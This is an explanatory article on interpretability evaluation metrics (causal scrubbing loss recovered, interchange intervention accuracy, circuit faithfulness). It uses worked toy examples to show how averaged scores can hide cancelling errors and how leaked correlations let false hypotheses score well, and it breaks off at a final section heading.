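# How average interchange scores hide cancelling errors and failures on individual inputs

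## What interchange scores measure and where the averaging happens

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, including what each part computes and how the parts pass results to one another. A network produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can read all of them and overwrite any of them while the network is running, so they can test claims about its inner workings experimentally. If a group of activations carries one piece of information and nothing else that matters, then replacing their values with those from a different input that shares that information should not change the network's behaviour.

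In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input, the base, while setting some activations to the values they take on a second input, the source. A hypothesis here is a claim about which parts of the network compute what, precise enough to determine which of these swaps should change the output and how. Published tests usually average the results of thousands of swaps into one score, which can be fairly high even when the hypothesis fails on many of the inputs.

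### One network, two inputs

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) introduces the idea with a network that takes in three numbers and is small enough to follow by hand. Three activations, A, B and C, feed a fourth, D, which determines whether the answer is True or False. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is greater than three, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number play no part. The high-level model is the hypothesis written out as variables and rules, with two comparisons joined by an OR. The alignment matches the model's variables to A, B and D.

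With (5, 6, 7) as the base and (8, 0, 4) as the source, the correct answer is True for both inputs. Overwriting A should change nothing, because the first number exceeds three in both, and neither should overwriting D, because at least one check succeeds in both. C has no role, so it can take its value from any source. B differs between the inputs, because 6 is above three and 0 is not. If B is swapped, the first check passes and the second fails, so the high-level model predicts that the OR remains True. A swap that should flip the output needs a base such as (2, 0, 4), where both checks fail and the answer is False. Moving in A from (8, 0, 4) should change that answer to True.

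A single successful swap is weak evidence. Suppose that A responds only to first numbers above six. Swapping A between the original two inputs then changes its activation, which is off for 5 and on for 8, but the answer stays True because B is already on. The error in the hypothesis shows up only on bases where the second number is small. So researchers make many swaps on many bases and need a way to combine the results.

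### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes all the swaps that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, all at the same time. It usually scores the result by the network's loss, which is lower the better the output fits the correct answer. The examples here use log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a hesitant one.

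The procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset. Its label will serve as the correct answer.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each activation that matters under the hypothesis, draw a new input from among those the hypothesis treats as equivalent, meaning that the corresponding high-level variable has the same value on both.
3. For each activation that does not matter, take its value on any input whatever. Unimportant activations that feed the same important one share a single random draw.
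4. Go one level further back and repeat, matching each time against the input just drawn, until only raw inputs are left.
5. Run the network forward on this patchwork and compute the loss against the reference label.
6. Repeat many times, average the losses, and compare that scrubbed loss with the average loss of the untouched network.

In the toy network, let the reference be (5, 6, 7) with the label True. For D, we can use any input that passes at least one check, such as (8, 0, 4). The input for A must then match (8, 0, 4) on the first check, as (9, 1, 2) does. The input for B must match it on the second check, which (8, 0, 4) fails, so we can use (1, 2, 6). C can come from any input. B was on for the reference and is now off, which is allowed because, under the hypothesis, D preserves only whether at least one check passed. Since A supposedly depends only on the first number, the second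 and third numbers entering A can come from yet another input.

The procedure treats the network as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The scrubbed network may never run on the reference input.

Interchange tests take replacement activations from real inputs because setting an activation to zero, or to its average, can put the network in a state it never normally enters. The resulting damage is then weak evidence of whether the activation carried relevant information. A value from another input keeps the activation's usual range and variety and removes only its connection to the current input.

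Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve behaviour. In the discussion under the online version of *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan and colleagues, 2022), a reader asked about also testing swaps that should change it. The reply was that such swaps might push the network so far from its normal operation that even a correct hypothesis would fail. Looking back, one author wrote there that the method's core contribution was to give a single number for a whole explanation, and doubted that anything simpler than making every swap together could do this.

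### What the percentage is a percentage of

A raw scrubbed loss is hard to read, so the researchers place it on a scale:

loss recovered = 100 × (shuffled-label loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled-label loss − original loss)

The untouched network's loss scores 100. The loss after shuffling the labels, so that each of the network's outputs is compared with the label of a random input, scores 0. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* justifies this baseline on the grounds that the goal is to explain why the network makes the guesses it makes. Someone with no idea why could propose that the outputs are unrelated to the inputs, and would then predict the shuffled-label loss.

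The score can fall outside the range 0 to 100, so it isn't the share of behaviour explained. If the swaps happen to improve the network's predictions, the scrubbed loss falls below the original and the score exceeds 100. If they raise the loss more than shuffling the labels does, the score is negative. The authors call the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treat it as an aid for comparing losses.

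The zero point has another problem. A confident network with shuffled labels is often confidently wrong, which is much worse than having no information. The same team's study of a parenthesis checker shows how much this matters. The checker is a small transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, and it classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers, each with two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the sequence. According to the hypothesis, two heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and a third checks whether the nesting depth, read from the right, ever goes negative.

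The researchers began with this broad claim. When they added detail about how the network computes each check, the loss recovered fell from 93% to 72%. About 26% of the strings in the data are balanced, so we can compare these results with a baseline that gives every string a 26% probability of being balanced.

| What produces the outputs | Average loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
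| Untouched network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Scrubbed: which heads carry which check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Scrubbed: the same, plus how the first check works | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Scrubbed: the broad claim, plus how the second check works | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Scrubbed: the broad claim, plus both details | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

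The constant guess uses no information about any particular string, yet it would score 87%. The most detailed hypothesis scores 72% with a loss of 1.22, more than twice the constant guess's 0.573. Rescoring the same experiments with the constant guess as the zero point changes 93% to about 48% and 72% to roughly minus 113%.

The detailed hypothesis still has some value. One of the researchers, who pointed out the comparison, argued that scrubbing leaves the network very confident, so its errors add a lot to the loss. He expected a simple refit of its output probabilities to do much better than the constant guess. The accuracy column gives this some support. The scrubbed network is right on 82% of strings, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%, so the network's output still carries information about the string. But it is hard to say how much of the original computation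 the hypothesis has captured, and the 72% score doesn't measure that.

A few months after publication, one of the authors acknowledged the same difficulty, writing under *Causal Scrubbing* that they had been wrong to think the scores were easy to interpret: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." They would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct if it scored around 95%. Lower scores suggested that an explanation was "partially correct", but there was no settled way to measure partial correctness.

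### Two other scores

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, avoids the problem of scaling a loss by counting. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it as the probability that the network and the high-level model give the same output after matching interventions:

IIA = E[ 1 if network output after the swap = high-level output after the matching swap, otherwise 0 ]

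The E stands for the average over interventions drawn from a probability distribution that the researcher has to choose. Unlike causal scrubbing, IIA includes swaps that should change the answer.

Their worked example takes two pairs of shapes as input, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. In the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. In the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair doesn't match. If the result of that first comparison is moved into the base, both results are "no match", and the network should now answer True.

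Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs for swapping either comparison alone. Geiger and colleagues built one network by hand so that every such swap produces the predicted output, which gives an IIA of 100%.

IIA also has a baseline well above zero. Suppose the researcher has aligned the first comparison with a part of the network that does nothing. Every swap then leaves the base answer in place, and that answer is still correct whenever base and source agree on whether their first pair matches. If all 81 inputs are equally likely, they agree five times in nine, so the inert part would score 56%.

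The third score comes from work on circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out some task, and researchers test it by disabling everything else. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes a sentence that breaks off just before a name. Mary and John have gone to a shop, for instance, and John is handing a drink to somebody. The right continuation is "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, a logit being the raw score the model gives to a candidate next word: the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Faithfulness in general means how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour. As a share of the average logit difference, the formula is:

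faithfulness = 100 × (circuit's average logit difference) / (full model's average logit difference)

The full model averaged 3.56. The circuit of 26 attention heads differed from that by 0.46, or 13%, which gives the published figure of 87%.

This percentage has no upper or lower limit either. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that it exceeds 100 when the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does, and is negative when the circuit prefers the wrong name. They also show that the score depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then divided, but one could instead compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, so the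 circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Averaging first gives 2 divided by 2.5, or 80%. The separate percentages are 50% and 200%, which average 125%. On the real circuit, Miller and colleagues found that averaging the separate percentages gave substantially higher scores than dividing the averages.

### Two averages inside one number

Behind a causal scrubbing score lie two layers of averaging. The first is over the swaps made on one input. Fix a reference input, draw many sets of allowed swaps, and average the resulting losses. Subtracting the network's original loss on that input gives the per-example change:

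per-example change = (average loss over the swaps on this input) − (original loss on this input)

The second layer is the average of these changes over all inputs in the dataset. It equals the scrubbed loss minus the original loss, the only part of the loss-recovered formula that depends on the hypothesis.

Each layer of averaging can hide something different. A per-example change of 0.5 may come from a change of about 0.5 on every swap, or from no change on nine swaps and a change of 5 on the tenth. The parenthesis checker is vulnerable to single bad swaps. When the researchers first tested the detail about nesting depth, they drew the input to one head separately at each position, up to 40 draws for one string. One draw with a trace of imbalance was enough to flip the verdict from confidently balanced to confidently unbalanced.

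In the same experiment, the second layer's average score hid a much higher loss on balanced strings. The average loss was 0.97, which gave a loss recovered of 77%, but the loss on balanced strings alone was 3.61. Balanced strings make up about a quarter of the data, so they account for nearly all of the 0.97. The scrubbed network did very well on the rest, so the 77% doesn't describe its performance on either group. The researchers found the split because they broke the loss down by label, and a group of inputs without an existing label would have been harder to notice.

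In practice, causal scrubbing often takes both averages in one step. In the pseudocode in *Causal Scrubbing*, each pass draws a new reference input and one new set of swaps, and the program returns the mean over all passes. The parenthesis study used 2,000 draws from a pool of 100,000 strings, so almost every string drawn was tested only once, with one set of swaps. That is enough for a decent estimate of the overall mean, but telling a string on which the hypothesis always fails from one that got a single unlucky set of swaps requires repeated swaps on the same string.

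IIA has the same two layers, with sources in place of sets of swaps. For each base, some share of the sources gives the predicted output, and IIA averages these shares over the bases. An IIA of 75% could mean that every base gives the predicted output with three quarters of its sources, or that three quarters of the bases do so with every source and the rest with none. The first pattern suggests that the hypothesis is somewhat wrong for every base, and the second that it is right for a set of bases someone might be able to describe.

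Wang and colleagues' circuit score doesn't need the first layer of averaging, over several runs of each prompt, because they averaged activations instead. They disabled the components outside the circuit by setting them to their mean activation over a set of similar prompts, so each test prompt needs only one run. They still averaged the results over test prompts before computing a percentage, so shortfalls on some prompts can offset overshoots on others.

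A high figure for loss recovered or for faithfulness might mean that performance held up on almost every input, or that large errors in opposite directions cancelled. IIA only counts misses, so they can't cancel. But a middling score on any of the three could come from small failures everywhere or from total failure on one kind of input. These averages don't identify the inputs and swaps for which the network behaves as the hypothesis predicts.

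## How gains on some inputs cancel losses on others

A test like causal scrubbing is easiest to check on a program whose workings the researchers already know. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) wrote several such programs, each a small graph of arithmetic or logical steps. They wrote true and false hypotheses about each graph and checked whether the false ones scored worse. Causal scrubbing runs on any graph of computations, so it treats these programs exactly as it would treat a trained network.

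### A case where the score works

The first toy network adds the first two of four digits, then the third, then the fourth. The researchers wrote one hypothesis for each of the 24 orders in which four digits can be added. They tested each hypothesis with 10,000 random draws, using squared error as the loss.

The order of addition matters because it determines the intermediate results. On the input (4, 9, 6, 1), which sums to 20, the network's first intermediate result is 4 + 9 = 13. Under a hypothesis that starts from the other end, this result would be 1 + 6 = 7, so the hypothesis allows a swap from any input whose last two digits sum to 7, such as (0, 2, 3, 4). But the network's first result on that input is 0 + 2 = 2, so the swap changes its answer from 20 to 9.

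The true order had a scrubbed loss of 0, against 68.2 for shuffled labels. Swapping the first two digits correctly made no difference, because the network adds them in a single step. Other rearrangements raised the loss, and the increase was larger when they got more intermediate results wrong. On this task, the average ranks the hypotheses in the right order.

However, this network's original error is zero on every input, so a swap that changes the answer can only increase the loss, and no other input's loss can fall to offset the increase.

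Another toy network illustrates a limitation unrelated to averaging. It compares two whole numbers from 1 to 9 by testing whether 1 divided by the first is less than 1 divided by the second. The hypothesis is that it tests whether the first number is larger. This scored a perfect 0, against 0.49 for shuffled labels, even though the hypothesis doesn't mention division. The two tests always agree for positive numbers, so every swap that the hypothesis allows is harmless. The hypothesis is accurate but incomplete, and a more detailed one would face a stricter test. As a commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* pointed out, a hypothesis that spells out the steps of one sorting algorithm would fail on a network that uses a different one. The two comparisons can also disagree on inputs outside the tested range. For −2 and 3, the network's test gives True and the simpler comparison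 gives False.

Scheurer and colleagues regard it as more serious when a hypothesis gets the network's outputs wrong and still passes. They built two examples.

### The wrong bit

The inputs in the first example are the four pairs of bits, which are equally common. The correct answer is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The network is bad at this task because it always returns the first bit. The hypothesis is that it returns the second bit, which is false on 01 and 10.

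Causal scrubbing doesn't detect this because it doesn't compare the high-level model's outputs with the network's. It only makes the swaps that the hypothesis allows, so here it can replace any input with one that has the same second bit. For 00, the replacement is either 00 or 10, so the network returns 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The same is true for the other three inputs, so the average error on each input is 0.5 whatever the correct answer is.

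| Input | Correct answer | Network's answer | Original error | Average error after swaps | Per-example change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The swaps break half of the network's correct answers and repair half of its wrong ones. The mean error is 0.5 both before and after the swaps. The simulation gave 0.51, and Scheurer and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling noise.

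They describe this as 100% of the loss recovered, since the scrubbed loss matches the original. But the score is undefined under the formula, because shuffled labels also give an error of 0.5, which makes the calculation zero divided by zero. The error is also 0.5 under both the false claim that neither bit matters and the true claim that only the first bit matters. When a network does no better than chance, its average error may not distinguish a good hypothesis from an empty one.

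### A network that adds 2 too many

The other example avoids this problem, because the network does much better than chance. Each input is three digits followed by either −1 or 1, and the correct answer is the sum of all four numbers. The network computes the sum and then adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. For (4, 9, 6, 1), the correct answer is 20 and the network answers 22.

The hypothesis is that the network adds up the first three elements and that the last element is irrelevant. This is false because changing the last element from 1 to −1 lowers the network's answer by 2. Causal scrubbing replaces the last element at random because it is irrelevant under the hypothesis.

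| Last element of the base | Last element after the swap | Share of swaps | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |

The errors after swapping are 0, 2 and 4, in proportions of 25%, 50% and 25%, and they average 2. Shuffled labels give 6.0, so the formula now has a proper scale:

loss recovered = 100 × (6.0 − 2.0) / (6.0 − 2.0) = 100%

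Half of the swaps change the network's answer by 2, which should never happen if the hypothesis is true, yet the score is still perfect. The per-example changes show the problem. On average, inputs ending in 1 improve by 1 because the swaps sometimes undo the network's mistake, while inputs ending in −1 get worse by 1 because the swaps sometimes double it. A test that reported only the worst allowed swap would also show that the hypothesis is false.

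The cancellation depends on the size of the network's mistake. If the network added no offset, each swap that changed the last element would raise the error by 2, and the mean error would rise from 0 to 1. With an offset of 1, replacing −1 with 1 raises the error from 1 to 3. Replacing 1 with −1 moves the answer from 1 too high to 1 too low, which leaves the absolute error unchanged (though a direct comparison of outputs would detect the change). The mean error then rises from 1 to 1.5. With an offset of 2, the mean error does not rise at all. The increase in mean error under the same false hypothesis therefore shrinks as the network gets worse at its task.

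The choice of loss matters too. These two examples use absolute error, whereas the 24 summation orders used squared error. Under squared error, the offset network starts with a loss of 4, and the swaps give losses of 0, 4 and 16, which average 6. The damage now outweighs the improvement, because an error of 4 counts four times as much as an error of 2. But the loss recovered would still be high, at about 96%, because shuffled labels would give a squared error of about 55.5. In the XOR example, squaring changes nothing, because every error is either 0 or 1.

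In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the developers of causal scrubbing argued that the method computes a prediction from a hypothesis, and that a false hypothesis can yield a true prediction. The prediction is that making all the allowed swaps will leave the average unchanged. In the offset example, this means that the mean error will stay at 2, which is correct even though the reason behind it is wrong. The developer regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses and thought it would have been clearer to say that it derives one strong prediction from each.

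Another commenter was about to reply that cancellation was already known and that the original write-up covered it, then found that it didn't. Scheurer and colleagues recommend examining the loss on individual inputs, and mention that researchers at Redwood told them they had started doing so.

### Cancellation inside a single input

The per-example change can also hide effects that cancel, because it is an average over swaps. This doesn't happen in the offset example, where every swap that affects an input ending in 1 lowers its error, and every swap that affects an input ending in −1 raises it. With a small change to the example, swaps that affect the same input can move its error in opposite directions.

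Suppose the last element takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and everything else stays the same. The network still adds 2 too many, and the last element is still irrelevant under the hypothesis.

| Last element of the base | Error if −1 comes in | Error if 0 comes in | Error if 1 comes in | Average | Per-example change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
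| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The overall mean is still 2, so the loss recovered is still 100%. For inputs ending in 0, two thirds of the swaps change the network's answer, but the per-example change is zero. A researcher who listed the changes input by input would see the problem on two thirds of the dataset but wrongly conclude that the hypothesis holds on the rest.

A reader of the post asked whether averaging the absolute differences between original and scrubbed losses would solve the problem. The reader guessed that it would, unless opposing causes balanced exactly on each example, which seemed less likely in practice. The inputs ending in 0 are a simple example of such a balance, but only if the researcher averages over swaps before taking the absolute value. For individual swaps, their absolute changes are 1, 0 and 1. Across the whole dataset, the mean absolute change is 0.67 with that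 averaging step and 0.89 without it.

Even a single swap can contain two errors that offset each other. Suppose the inputs had two of these final elements and the hypothesis wrongly treated both as irrelevant. A swap that raised one from −1 to 1 and lowered the other from 1 to −1 would not change the answer. Other draws would change the sum, so several swaps on the same input would probably reveal an error that a single swap might miss.

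### How much can cancel

Both published examples require a network that makes mistakes, because a swap can't correct an answer that was already right. This limits how much cancellation can occur, and readers can calculate the limit from the published averages.

Accuracy is the simplest case. Suppose a network is right on 99 of 100 inputs, and also right on 99 after one swap on each. At most one input can have gone from wrong to right, so at most one can have gone from right to wrong. The unchanged accuracy can therefore hide changes in correctness on at most two inputs.

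The same reasoning works for any loss that can't go below zero, which includes absolute error, squared error and log loss. Call an increase in loss on an input damage and a decrease improvement, and average each over the whole dataset, counting zero where there is none. Then:

mean change = mean damage − mean improvement

mean absolute change = mean damage + mean improvement

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the mean absolute change is larger than the mean change by exactly twice the mean improvement. An input whose original loss is 0.3 can improve by at most 0.3, because its loss can't fall below zero. The mean improvement therefore can't exceed the mean original loss, which gives the limit:

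mean absolute change ≤ mean change + 2 × mean original loss

The right-hand side is just the original and scrubbed losses added together. The argument works equally well for the changes on single swaps.

If the original loss is zero, the mean absolute change equals the mean change, so no changes can cancel. The network that added four digits correctly therefore couldn't have shown the problem. The table uses per-example changes to compare the limit with the toy examples.

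| Toy network | Original loss | Scrubbed loss | Mean change | Mean absolute change | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of four digits, true order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR, wrong bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Offset of 2, last element −1 or 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Offset of 2, last element −1, 0 or 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 4 |

The examples with cancellation stay well within the limit. The XOR case would reach it only if the swaps reversed every answer the network gives, but half of the random swaps bring in the same answer as before.

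Among trained networks, the limit rules out substantial cancellation in the parenthesis checker's scores. Its original loss was only 0.0003, so the swaps had almost no room to lower the loss on some inputs and offset increases on others.

There is no such protection for scores built on the logit difference, which has no best possible value.

Language models also leave more room for improvement on individual inputs when the score is a loss, since even a good model is often unsure of the next word. Chan and colleagues studied a small language model with two layers of attention heads, focusing on its induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. For example, if "Dursley" has already appeared and the model splits it into "D", "urs" and "ley", a second "urs" leads these heads to predict "ley". The researchers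 chose examples ending in pieces of text after which this method tends to help. The model's log loss on these examples rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when they fed the induction heads a different sequence.

The researchers took the 0.053 increase as confirmation that the heads contribute significantly, which seems right. But the mean absolute change could be anywhere from 0.053 (if the swaps improved no predictions) to 0.373.

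The gap matters more once a hypothesis scores well. The team then tested explanations of what information the induction heads use, on a scale where a loss of 0.213 scores 0% and the original loss of 0.160 scores 100%. The standard account of induction heads scored only 35%. Three rounds of refinement brought the score to 91%, which means that the swaps raised the mean loss by only about 0.005. The upper limit on the mean absolute change is still about 0.325, more than 60 times as large. The swaps might have barely affected any prediction, or they might have substantially improved some and damaged others.

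The toy graphs don't show how often cancellation occurs in trained networks, and Scheurer and colleagues make no claim about it. They describe their examples as somewhat artificial and call for tests on more realistic models. The induction experiments would be a convenient place to start, because all of an example's swapped activations came from one fixed partner sequence. Averaging the absolute difference between the scrubbed and original loss on each example would give the mean absolute change.

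## How broken correlations can make a false hypothesis score well

In the examples so far, swaps improved the network's answers only when a random draw happened to undo a mistake. Swaps can also improve answers systematically, because they break correlations that the network maintains.

The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* proves which correlations survive the procedure. After scrubbing, the values that each step in the high-level model receives still occur in the same combinations, and with the same frequencies, as in the original data. Otherwise, the procedure combines inputs as randomly as possible. If the network relied on a correlation that the hypothesis leaves out, breaking it usually raises the loss. But some correlations make the network perform worse, and breaking those lowers the loss.

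### The hash-guessing game

A hash function scrambles a number into a string of bits with no visible pattern. In the appendix's example, each input is a number and a game mode, which is equally often EASY or HARD. The network's task is to guess the last bit of the number's hash. It can answer "0", "1" or "I don't know", and the payoffs depend on the mode.

| Mode | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
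|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The network can't compute hashes, so its guesses are right half the time. Guessing in EASY mode scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 on average. Guessing in HARD mode would score 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, so the best policy in HARD mode is to answer "I don't know" and score 0. A network that follows this policy averages 0.25 overall.

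The hypothesis is that the network outputs its guess on EASY inputs and the correct answer on HARD inputs. The second part is false because the network never gives the correct answer on a HARD input. Causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that has the same output under the hypothesis.

Take a HARD input whose correct answer is 1. If zeros and ones are equally common among both hashes and guesses, half of the replacements are HARD inputs whose correct answer is also 1. The network outputs "I don't know" on those and scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which the network guesses 1. That guess may be wrong for the EASY input, but it is right for the HARD input being scored, so it scores 10. The average score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.

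For an EASY input on which the network guesses 1, half of the replacements are EASY inputs with the same guess, which don't change the score. The other half are HARD inputs, which change the answer to "I don't know". This lowers the average score in EASY mode from 0.5 to 0.25.

| Input | Share of inputs | Original score | Average score after swaps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASY, network guesses right | 25% | 2 | 1 | −1 |
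| EASY, network guesses wrong | 25% | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| HARD | 50% | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| All inputs | 100% | 0.25 | 2.625 | +2.375 |

The network still can't compute a hash. The extra points come from the hypothesis, which assigns the correct bit to every HARD input, and the procedure uses that bit to choose the replacements. The replacements also break the link between HARD mode and "I don't know", so the leaked answers can be used on the inputs where they raise the score most.

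On its own, this result would look suspicious because the loss recovered is far above 100%. If we treat the loss as minus the score, and shuffle the modes along with the correct bits, the baseline score is −1.125 and the loss recovered is about 273%. The bigger danger is that the surplus can hide an omission elsewhere. Suppose the network also earned 2.375 points per input from an unrelated skill, and the hypothesis wrongly treated that skill as irrelevant, so scrubbing removed those points. The average score would be 2.625 both before and after scrubbing, and the loss recovered would be 100%.

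Here too, the network has plenty of room to improve, since a perfect player would average 6 points.

### Noise that shrinks when split

The appendix's other example, which doesn't rely on leaked answers, starts from a toy network that stores two independent quantities in one activation, so that each slightly distorts the reading of the other. Across many inputs, this distortion behaves like random noise. If a hypothesis leaves this noise unexplained, scrubbing replaces it with the noise from another input. This changes which inputs have the errors, but the average size of the errors stays about the same.

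Causal scrubbing also lets researchers rewrite the network in any form that gives the same output on every input. One such rewrite splits the noise into two halves. The halves are equal on any single input, but if scrubbing draws them from different inputs, they sometimes have opposite signs and offset each other.

Suppose the noise is +2 or −2 with equal probability and the loss is squared error, so the original loss is 4. If the noise is split into two equal halves, each half is +1 or −1. When the halves are drawn independently, they sum to −2 a quarter of the time, 0 half the time and +2 a quarter of the time, so the mean squared error falls to 2. In general, splitting noise into *k* equal parts and drawing them independently divides its variance by *k*.

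This surplus can also hide a missing mechanism. Suppose the network also computes a useful term that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the hypothesis wrongly omits it. Scrubbing then replaces the term with a random value that is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, which adds 2 to the mean squared error. The scrubbed loss is 2 + 2 = 4, the same as the original, even though the network uses the omitted term on every input.

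Irrelevant activations that feed the same important step must share one draw, which gives some protection. But a researcher can attach one half of the noise to each of the two stored quantities, so the halves feed different steps and no longer have to share a draw. According to the appendix, shared and separate draws are both reasonable experiments that test subtly different hypotheses. The appendix also rules out always sampling everything separately, partly because an equivalent rewrite of the network has different parts and so would be sampled differently.

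### Letting an opponent add structure

The developers would have liked causal scrubbing to work like a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs, but they conclude in the appendix that it can't. They guess that no efficient procedure rejects every false explanation and that the problem is probably NP-hard, in which case most computer scientists would expect it to have no fast general solution.

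A weaker check has been proposed, credited in large part to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. An opponent adds details to the hypothesis and looks for an addition that changes the score considerably. If one exists, the original hypothesis left out something important.

The join of two hypotheses adds detail by permitting a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. Equivalently, each variable in the joined high-level model holds a pair of values, one from each hypothesis, and a replacement must match both values.

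In the hash game, the opponent can add to the hypothesis that the mode matters. HARD inputs can then replace only HARD inputs, and EASY inputs only EASY ones. The average drops from 2.625 to 0.25, which exposes the leak. In the noise example, the opponent adds that the two halves must come from the same input. The noise then contributes its full 4 again and the omitted term still contributes 2, so the loss rises from 4 to 6.

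Every swap that the joined hypothesis permits in the hash game leaves the answer unchanged, so the hypothesis scores exactly what the untouched network scores, and adding to it wouldn't change the score. Yet it includes the false claim that the network works out the correct bit on HARD inputs. The check finds missing structure, but it doesn't remove unnecessary false structure.

An opponent can also add so much detail that no swaps remain, which always restores the original loss. The opponent can therefore attack any hypothesis whose scrubbed loss differs from the original, and someone has to decide how large a change counts as considerable.

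The appendix leaves open the harder case in which the opponent also rewrites the network, in a form that doesn't fit the first hypothesis. For example, one hypothesis about a sum of four digits might have *a* + *b* as its first intermediate result, while the opponent's has *a* + *c*. A swap of *a* + *b* then has no counterpart in the opponent's graph, so it can't be checked there. The developers did not know how to join such hypotheses in general, and ARC had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it. The developers considered this a serious gap because rewriting is so important in practice. They also had no settled way to reward more specific explanations, though they suggested a limit on how much randomness a hypothesis may remove from the swaps.

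### The worst set of swaps and the worst single swap

The same idea came up in 2023 in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. One of the method's developers asked why the test should use the fullest collection of permitted swaps and not the most damaging one, since any such collection should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. He realised that choosing a more damaging collection amounts to letting an opponent pick a second hypothesis and scrubbing under the join of the two.

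A co-author of the post replied that looking only at the worst experiment would avoid the cancellation in their examples. Another participant pointed out that picking the single worst swap differs from picking the worst join. A join still draws replacements at random from a group of inputs, though a smaller one. This difference determines which of the toy failures each test can catch.

| Toy failure | Untouched network | All permitted swaps | With an opponent's addition | Worst swap on each input |
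|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, wrong bit (mean error) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Offset of 2 (mean error) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Hash game (mean score, higher is better) | 0.25 | 2.63 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Split noise with an omitted term (mean squared error) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 16 |

For the XOR network, the opponent can add that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. This stops the swaps between 01 and 11, which were correcting wrong answers, but leaves the swaps between 00 and 10, half of which make the output worse. The mean error rises to 0.75.

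No restriction of this kind exposes the failure in the offset network. An opponent can narrow down which inputs exchange their last elements, but within any such group, 1 replaces −1 exactly as often as −1 replaces 1, so the changes still cancel. To catch this failure, the tester has to choose the replacement directly.

The participant suggested replacing all the inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent with one of them. In the offset example, giving every input a last element of 1 raises the mean error from 2 to 3. But on the XOR network, any fixed choice still leaves one right and one wrong answer in each pair, so the mean error stays at 0.5. Choosing the worst replacement separately for each input exposes the errors in both examples.

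The hash game shows why a tester should watch for changes in either direction. The opponent's addition lowers the score from 2.63 to that of the untouched network. A tester who looked only for damage would find nothing wrong, but the drop reveals that the hypothesis is false.

The error on the worst swap is a poor measure of how wrong a hypothesis is, as the post's author acknowledged in the same discussion. If only one input in a thousand in the offset example ended in −1, about 0.2% of random swaps would change the network's answer, but the largest error would still be 4, the same as when half the inputs end in −1. A researcher who refined the hypothesis step by step might see no improvement in the largest error until the last bad swap disappeared.

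### Worst-case tests on trained networks

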